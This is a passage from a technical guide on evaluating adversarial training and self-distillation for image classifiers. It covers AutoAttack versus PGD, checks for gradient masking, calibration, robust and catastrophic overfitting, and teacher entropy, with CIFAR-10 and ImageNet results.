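where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is positive while the classification is correct, so the attack succeeds when the ratio changes sign. Multiplying every logit by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike. For logits of 6, 2 and 0, the DLR loss is −0.67, and it is still −0.67 if the logits are halved, whereas the cross-entropy rises from 0.02 to 0.17. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one wrong class at a time, so the attack does not spread its effort over all of them. This version needs at least four classes.

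In Croce and Hein's tests on published defences, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The most effective ordinary PGD setting left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. The automatic step size lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%. They then ran the full AutoAttack on more than 50 networks. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 points for 13 networks.

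In a recent example from single-step training, Mehouachi and Jabari report that ℓᵖ-FGSM reaches 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The difference in attacks does not explain all of this 8.9-point gap, because the two figures appear to come from separate training runs, with clean accuracies of 81.67% and 79.81%. For an older method, RS-FGSM, the same two tables list 0% under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack, which would be very unlikely if both attacks had been run on the same networks.

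The benchmark protocol applies both attacks to the same checkpoints, which makes the comparison cleaner. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three seeds. The ℓᵖ-FGSM figures come from Mehouachi and Jabari, and the rest come from Pan and Yao. LIET and SSAT are also single-step methods.

| Method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | 46.31% | 44.33% | 2.0 |
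| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
| ℓᵖ-FGSM | 51.97% | 46.77% | 5.2 |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |

The choice of attack changes the ranking. LIET leads averaged PGD-AT by 1.8 points under PGD but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. SSAT appears 5 points more robust than plain PGD-AT under PGD but is 6 points worse under AutoAttack. Self-distillation may show a milder version of this effect. ADR gained 2.3 points over PGD-AT under a 100-step attack but only 1.6 under AutoAttack, although these figures also come from different runs.

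Several programming errors can make even AutoAttack too weak. The attack must receive logits, because applying the softmax first brings the rounding problem back. The network must be in evaluation mode so that batch normalisation uses its stored averages. If the final model uses averaged weights, the attack must target those weights, because attacking the student and then testing the averaged network measures only how well the adversarial examples transfer.

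### Step 4: look for gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network appear robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. AutoAttack catches many cases, partly because one of its attacks, Square, uses no gradients. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that masking therefore does not affect Square. But when a network's gradients are useful, Square is a weaker search than a gradient attack, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. The following signs call for further investigation.

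| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
| --- | --- |
| A single-step attack fools more images than a multi-step one | The multi-step attack has the same limit and more chances to use it |
| Square fools images that withstand the gradient attacks | Square has less information about the network |
| Examples made on another network succeed more often than direct attacks | An attack on the network itself should find them or better ones |
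| Many gradients are exactly zero | PGD cannot move the corresponding colour values |
| Dividing the logits by a constant greatly changes accuracy under PGD | The network's decisions have not changed |
| Accuracy keeps falling as steps or restarts increase | The attack had not finished, so the earlier figure was too high |
| Accuracy stays above chance at ε = 128/255 | The attack can turn every image into the same grey square |

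Running PGD with perturbation limits of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 on the 0–255 scale shows whether accuracy falls steadily as the limit increases. At 128, an attack can set every colour value to the middle of the range, which makes all images identical. With ten equally common classes, no network can then classify more than 10% of the images correctly, so any higher accuracy means that the attack has failed.

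The logit test takes just as little compute. Croce and Hein applied it to a published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before running a 100-step PGD attack. Without the division, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone brought the measured robustness much closer to the true value. A self-distilled network has smaller logits, so the test should also multiply them by 2 or 5, which concentrates the attack on the strongest rival class. The lowest accuracy at any scale is the most reliable estimate of robustness.

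For the transfer test, the best source of adversarial examples is the PGD-AT control, since it has the same architecture and training images. The examples should fool the control with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner found that the transfer rate between two ordinary MNIST networks approached 100% once their confidence setting reached 20, but transfer to a distilled network needed a setting of 40. A test with lower-confidence examples would have made the distilled network look more robust than it was.

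If an attack fails unexpectedly, the developer should find out why before claiming robustness. Carlini and Wagner gave this advice after repairing an attack that had failed against defensive distillation for a superficial reason.

### Step 5: measure confidence separately on clean and attacked images

Claims about overconfidence need their own measurements, which are each checkpoint's accuracy, average maximum probability and ECE on both clean and attacked test images. The average maximum probability minus the accuracy shows whether the network is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE alone does not.

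Combining clean and attacked images can hide large calibration errors. Suppose a network has 83% accuracy and 70% average confidence on clean images, and 52% accuracy and 65% average confidence on attacked ones. It is underconfident by 13 points on clean images and overconfident by 13 points on attacked ones. In a combined set with equal numbers of each, accuracy and average confidence are both 67.5%, so the network appears well calibrated.

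Calibration figures depend on the attack, so a report must name the one it used. PGD with a fixed number of steps, such as 20, is suitable because it perturbs every image and keeps increasing the loss after the prediction has changed. AutoAttack is less suitable because its standard program returns the original image when all four attacks fail, so its output mixes clean and adversarial images. A report should therefore use AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy and PGD to measure calibration.

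Lower confidence doesn't show that a network is more robust, because scaling down the logits lowers confidence without changing any predicted class. The same scaling can also greatly improve calibration. Suppose a network gives every attacked image logits of 6, 2 and 0 in some order and is right half the time. Its confidence is 0.98 and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 48%. Dividing all its logits by 4 lowers the confidence to 0.63 and the ECE to 13%, while the true robust accuracy stays at 50%.

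This division also provides a control for calibration. Guo and colleagues recommended it, under the name temperature scaling, to correct overconfident networks, with the divisor chosen on held-out images. Applying it to the PGD-AT control takes seconds and requires no retraining. If the self-distilled network's ECE is no lower than the rescaled control's, a single constant could have replaced the teacher for calibration.

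However, a single divisor cannot correct both errors in the network that was underconfident on clean images and overconfident on attacked ones, because the clean images would need larger logits and the attacked images smaller ones. If self-distillation produced low ECE on both sets where the rescaled control could not, that would be a real improvement in calibration, but not evidence of greater robustness.

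## Where the benefit shrinks or fails

A gain that appears in every test on one network and dataset can still disappear with longer training, a larger network or more data. Some of these limits arise because the mixed target gets closer to a one-hot label as the network learns.

### The softening fades

Suppose that the student fits its mixed target exactly in every epoch and that the teacher and the student classify the same image. The one-hot label gives the wrong classes no probability, so the target gives them α times what the teacher gave them. The student's probability of being wrong then follows

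$$\gamma_t = \alpha\,\gamma_{t-1}, \qquad \gamma_n = \alpha^n\,\gamma_0$$

For any constant α below 1, the target ends up at the one-hot label, and a larger α only delays this. With α = 0.8, for example, a value of 0.45 falls to 0.15 after five epochs and 0.05 after ten.

A running average of past predictions delays it further. Each update keeps a share η of the stored error probability and replaces the rest with the student's error probability, which is α times the stored value. Each epoch therefore multiplies the stored value by 1 − (1−η)(1−α). The table shows how many epochs the stored value takes to halve.

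| α | Previous-epoch teacher | Running average, η = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 138 |

Real targets harden more slowly than in this calculation because no network fits them exactly, especially on attacked images at a high learning rate. The calculation becomes more realistic after the first cut in the learning rate, when the network starts to fit its training images closely. If the mixing weight α grows linearly to 0.8, it has reached only 0.4 by then, which is too low to keep the targets soft for long. With exact fitting, an error probability of 0.45 would fall to about 0.005 within five epochs of the cut. Raising α to its final value by the first cut would slow this hardening, whereas giving the teacher clean images makes the targets harder.

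Logging the average of α(1−q_true), the probability mass that the teacher shifts from the true class to other classes, shows the fading during a training run. If the average approaches zero while robust training accuracy is still rising, the run has reverted to PGD-AT. The average should cover only the hard training images, because the values for easy ones are near zero from early on.

### Running targets can still fit wrong labels

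Liu, Razavian and colleagues observed this kind of fading on unperturbed images in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020). They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels flipped at random. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network at first predicted the true class for many mislabelled images but later memorised the wrong labels. A running average of its predictions, with a momentum of 0.7, eventually fitted the wrong labels too.

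They also added a KL term that drew the network towards this kind of running average. With a weight of λ = 1, equivalent to a mixed target with α = 0.5, the network memorised the wrong labels much as it had without the term. Larger weights delayed memorisation but did not prevent it, and they reduced the share of correct predictions. The network first fitted its own early predictions, right or wrong, and then the wrong labels.

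The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, early-learning regularisation, uses the stored prediction s differently:

$$H(y,p) + \lambda\,\log\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\,s_i\Big)$$

A KL term moves each probability towards its stored value, from above or below. The new term makes the class with the highest stored probability more likely, however likely it already is. For example, if there are two classes and the true class has a stored probability of 0.7 and a current one of 0.9, then with λ = 1 the KL term's gradient on the true logit is +0.20, which lowers the logit. The new term's gradient is −0.11, which raises it. When the label is wrong, the new term counteracts it. With 40% wrong labels, the method raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100.

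The same remedy looks unsuitable for adversarial training. The one-hot label is usually correct there, so the new term would push in the same direction as the label and increase overconfidence. Random labels on 40% of the images are also a harsher test than adversarial training. Temporal ensembling lost only about one point between its best and last epochs on CIFAR-10, so a delay can be enough if training ends in time.

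Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, criticise PS-KD, DLB and similar methods because they stay anchored to the original hard labels. Their alternative, DPS, uses the label only as a starting point. In most of their tests, the label starts with a weight of 1,000. After every epoch, DPS multiplies all existing weights by 0.95 and adds the newest prediction with a weight of 1. The original label therefore makes up 81% of the target after 50 epochs, 23% after 100 and 2% after 150. By then, only what the network has already learned from the label pulls the target back towards it.

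With 20% random labels on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's best accuracy was 93.4% with DPS, 93.1% with temporal ensembling and 86.8% with ordinary training. PS-KD and DLB did worse than DPS and temporal ensembling in a comparison at the same noise level. Temporal ensembling keeps a one-hot term in its loss and still came within 0.3 points of DPS, so a long memory of past predictions seems to account for most of the benefit here. Removing the one-hot term mattered more with 80% random labels, where DPS reached 77.5% and temporal ensembling 72.6%.

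Accuracy fell when Adelöw and colleagues reduced the label's starting weight from 1,000 to 50 and the multiplier to 0.9, probably because the targets relied on predictions too early. The risk of dropping the label is probably greater in adversarial training, because early predictions are even less reliable under attack.

### When the teacher has already overfitted

A soft target helps little if it comes from a network that has memorised the training images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs and saved the weights from the last epoch and from the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy, usually between epochs 100 and 120. They then used each saved network as the teacher for a new student with the same architecture. The teacher from the best epoch reduced the student's robust overfitting, and the teacher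 from the last epoch made it worse.

A previous-epoch teacher resembles the good teacher around the first cut in the learning rate and the bad one by the end of training. Freezing the teacher at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images could avoid this decline, and those weights are already saved for early stopping. Freezing also stops the target from hardening. This variant would need its own test, because Lee and Chung trained their students from scratch, whereas here the student would continue from the teacher's weights.

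#### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung trace the problem to certain training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and attacked the training images at each network's best epoch. They called an image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly.

| Network | Unlearnable, CIFAR-10 | Learnable, CIFAR-10 |
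| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

They conclude that whether an image is unlearnable depends on the network, because small networks cannot represent the features needed to classify it robustly. This differs from the hypothesis that the labels are unsuitable, since the labels are the same for every network. But the counts come from training images, and large networks also memorise faster, so some images may have left the unlearnable set because the wide networks had already memorised them by their best epoch.

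Lee and Chung also shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a small network, ResNet-18, with PGD-AT. It reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on those images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images, however, clearly reduced robust test accuracy. The network therefore learned almost nothing useful from the correct labels of the unlearnable images, which agrees with the earlier random-label test on the hardest 5,000 images.

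Between the best and last epochs of PGD-AT, 10.2% of the test images lost their robustness and 3.3% gained it. With TRADES, 7.3% lost it and 3.7% gained it. The losses clearly exceed the gains, so random fluctuation alone doesn't explain robust overfitting. Without an attack, the network from the last epoch still correctly classified more than 95% of the images that had lost their robustness.

#### Why an uncertain teacher helps

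The theory in Lee and Chung has two classes and a small two-layer network as the student. Every image consists of several patches, one with a useful feature and the rest with random noise. In most images the student can detect the feature. In a few it cannot, because the model forces its weights to ignore that feature. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. The student learns the feature that it can detect. Its loss on the learnable images becomes small, and so do their gradients.
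2. The unlearnable images still have a large loss. The student can reduce it only by memorising their noise patches, and an attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new image to change its classification.

Whether the second stage happens depends on the teacher's prediction for the unlearnable images. At first the student gives each class a probability of about ½. A one-hot label or a confident teacher sets a target of 1, so the gradient on the student's output is ½ − 1 = −½ and pushes the student to memorise. If the teacher also predicts ½, the gradient is zero. Lee and Chung prove that the robust test error approaches zero with the uncertain teacher but is at least about one half with the confident teacher or one-hot labels. The result for the uncertain teacher holds at least for longer than memorisation takes with the confident one.

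Their students learn only from the teacher. If the one-hot label keeps a share of 1−α, an uncertain teacher produces a target of 1 − α/2 and a gradient of

$$\tfrac12 - \Big(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\Big) = -\frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

At α = 0.8 this is a fifth of the one-hot gradient, which weakens the pressure to memorise but does not remove it. As the student begins to memorise, a previous-epoch teacher also becomes more confident.

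The model simplifies how the failure occurs in practice. It gives the student no access to some features, allows only a handful of unlearnable images, and measures test error only on learnable ones. Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the general pattern. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, robust test accuracy fell with PGD-AT and with a confident teacher, but stayed stable with an uncertain one.

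#### Entropy as a warning sign

A teacher's confidence predicts its student's robustness better than the teacher's own robustness does. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, an earlier study by the same researchers, compared four public networks as teachers for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It measured each teacher's confidence by the entropy of its predictions on adversarial images made to fool the student. The late decline is how much the student's accuracy under a 20-step attack falls from its best epoch to its last.

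| Teacher | Entropy | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's late decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Low | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | High | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Low | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | High | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. These teachers also differ in size and training, so the table alone does not show that entropy makes the difference. In a further test, the researchers kept one high-entropy teacher and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its output. The more of the label they added, the more the students' predictions on attacked images varied with the sample of training data, and robust overfitting tended to increase with this variation. This test is stronger evidence than the table because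 only the sharpness of the target changed.

Lee and Chung used the idea to choose teachers by their average entropy on unlearnable images under a 10-step attack. They could identify those images well enough with a single PGD-AT network at its best epoch, rather than 60 networks. Across 19 public teachers, higher entropy correlated with more robust students, while the teachers' AutoAttack accuracy correlated negatively with that of their students.

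They then compared two teachers using five distillation methods. One teacher's predictions had an average entropy of 0.059, about the same as giving one class a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The other's had an average entropy of 1.882, about the same as splitting the probability evenly among six or seven of the ten classes. Students of the low-entropy teacher averaged 40.7% under AutoAttack at the last epoch, after a late decline of 7.2 points. Students of the high-entropy teacher averaged 50.6%, after a decline of 0.5 points.

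A large separate teacher can make confident, low-entropy predictions on images that its student cannot learn robustly, because the teacher has learned robust features that the student cannot represent. In self-distillation, the previous-epoch teacher has the same architecture as its student, so if it is confident about images that the architecture cannot learn robustly, it has probably memorised them.

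The images to monitor are those that the PGD-AT control misclassifies under attack at its best epoch. Logging the teacher's entropy on attacked versions of these images after each epoch shows when the teacher starts to memorise them. No published threshold applies, because Lee and Chung compared finished teachers, not successive epochs of one run. A steep fall in entropy after the first learning-rate cut would still be a reason to freeze the teacher or use a longer average.

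### Single-step training can still collapse

Robust overfitting develops over many epochs, but catastrophic overfitting can destroy the robustness of a network in less than one epoch when it is trained with a single-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took 75 batches.

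The training program can detect little of this, as a series with checkpoints every 100 batches shows. The table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one.

| Measurement | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under a 10-step attack | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

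Pan also saved a running average of the weights (η = 0.9995), whose robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the optimiser back, and Pan describes the collapse as a drift in a direction to which the loss is insensitive.

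A previous-epoch teacher is unlikely to stop this drift. Its weights predate the collapse only until the current epoch ends, when the collapsed network becomes the teacher. If the teacher classifies clean images, its targets do not reveal the problem either, because clean accuracy improves during the collapse. The student also still trains on single-step examples, which the collapsed network classifies correctly. The distillation term of *Learn from the Past* helped keep single-step training stable at ε = 16/255, but that method also changes the weight updates.

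Much of the average's resistance to collapse comes from how slowly it updates. With η = 0.9995, the 75 batches of the collapse contribute less than 4% of the average. Pan also offers a formal argument that averaging cancels the drift, but it assumes that the drift is stationary for the average and keeps growing for the raw weights. The measurements are more convincing. In 11 published CIFAR-10 runs where the raw network collapsed, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and did not collapse in the other seven.

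Pan's remedy uses the averaged weights directly, without a teacher. After every epoch, the program measures accuracy on held-out images under a 10-step attack. If accuracy has fallen too far below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Pan combined this reset with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. With the reset, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45% over four seeds, almost the same as the 50.49% that Pan and Yao measured for multi-step PGD-AT with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, 0.25 points above the multi-step reference, with roughly half the computation.

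The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the weights drift in a consistent direction and their average eventually drifts with them. The saved weights are then no longer safe to return to. Constantly pulling the weights towards their average does not solve this, because even a moderate pull also held back useful changes and destroyed training.

Anyone who combines self-distillation with a single-step attack should therefore test held-out images with at least ten attack steps. In Pan's runs, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the 10-step attack defeated the network. The similarity between the two attack directions gives an earlier warning, since it fell over 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, but checking once per epoch would miss the drop. Pan recomputed the averages stored in the batch normalisation layers before each measurement. Without this step, the difference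 between the raw and averaged weights disappeared.

### Larger networks and more data

The gains from self-distillation are small compared with the effects of network size and training data. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Lee and Chung's comparison, a WideResNet-94-16, reaches 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The best self-distillation results on a ResNet-18 or its variants are close to 51% under AutoAttack.

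Comparing networks of similar size is more informative. The table shows ReBAT, which uses an averaged teacher and gentler learning-rate cuts, alongside networks from Lee and Chung's list that were trained with 100 million generated images.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT, CIFAR-10 only | 81.86% | 51.13% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Generated images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
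| WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT, CIFAR-10 only | 85.25% | 54.78% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Generated images | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |

On the small network, the version trained with generated images is 7.4 points more robust than ReBAT and 5.5 points more accurate on clean images. The training methods also differ in other ways, so the generated images may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is several times the roughly one point that distillation adds to weight averaging on a small network.

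Self-distillation should help less with this much data, for two reasons. First, a network has little chance to memorise an image it rarely sees. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs uses each of its 50,000 images 200 times, or 10 million in total. Drawing 10 million from 100 million generated images would use each one only 0.1 times on average. Second, there is no previous epoch to learn from, because the run ends before going through the data once. Stored predictions would almost never be reused, and a saved copy of the network would have to be replaced after a fixed number of updates instead of after each epoch, a problem that averaged weights avoid.

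Soft targets may still help when the network memorises less, because a generated image can be ambiguous or carry the wrong label. Training the same network on the same generated images with and without the teacher, using weight averaging in both runs, would test this. If robust accuracy on held-out images is still rising at the end of the run without the teacher, there is no robust overfitting to prevent, so any gain from the teacher must have another cause.

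A public teacher can also make self-distillation unnecessary on a small network. With the high-entropy teacher that Lee and Chung used, the best of the five distillation methods gave their student 52.73% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.26% on clean images at the last epoch. ReBAT's small network, which is similar but not identical to theirs, reached 51.22% under AutoAttack at its last epoch. Self-distillation has the advantage when no suitable teacher exists for the dataset, or when the developer cannot use one trained on extra data.

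### Clean accuracy

Softer targets often lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the drop ranged from almost nothing with ADR on a ResNet-18 to 13 points with a large constant mixing weight in self-guided label refinement. But clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether distillation has worked. In Lee and Chung's comparison of low- and high-entropy teachers, the two groups of students averaged 84.3% and 85.1% on clean images, although their AutoAttack accuracies differed by ten points. If clean accuracy falls soon after the teacher's term takes effect and robust accuracy does not rise, α is probably too large or started too early.

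### ImageNet and other kinds of perturbation

The ImageNet results for previous-epoch targets, such as the small gain Kim and colleagues reported for PS-KD, come from training on unperturbed images. In ImageNet tests by Adelöw and colleagues, the best existing self-distillation method improved on ordinary training by about 0.8 points with a ResNet-152 and 1.2 points with a DenseNet-264.

These gains may not carry over to adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found severe robust overfitting on ImageNet, which leaves more for a good teacher to prevent. But a teacher from one epoch earlier is thousands of updates old on ImageNet. The usual perturbation limit of 4/255 is also smaller than on CIFAR-10, so perturbation should make fewer labels unsuitable. ADR gained 1.4 points under AutoAttack on TinyImageNet, which resembles ImageNet more than CIFAR-10 does, but its images are much smaller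 than ImageNet's.

A network that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. Adelöw and colleagues tested PS-KD on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with corruptions such as noise and blur. The networks had trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, without attacks.

| Network | Ordinary training | Temporal ensembling | PS-KD | DPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 73.31% | 73.22% | 74.28% | 74.88% |
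| DenseNet-121 | 73.36% | 73.09% | 74.30% | 74.85% |
| ViT-B | 91.17% | 91.31% | 91.38% | 91.57% |

PS-KD gained about one point on the two convolutional networks and 0.2 on the vision transformer, which is within the variation between runs. Temporal ensembling did not help on the convolutional networks, although it was among the best methods when labels were wrong. Corruptions are not chosen to fool the network, so these gains are weak evidence of robustness to an attack with a different shape or limit. A developer who expects such attacks should include them in the final test.

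Certified robustness is stricter because it requires a proof that no perturbation within the limit changes the prediction. Soft targets do not provide this proof, so the method of Melis and colleagues would still need its certified bound if a previous-epoch teacher replaced their finished one. The replacement would avoid a separate training run but make the early targets much less accurate. Success would have to be measured by certified accuracy, since a network's accuracy under AutoAttack can rise while the share of images with a proof stays the same or falls.
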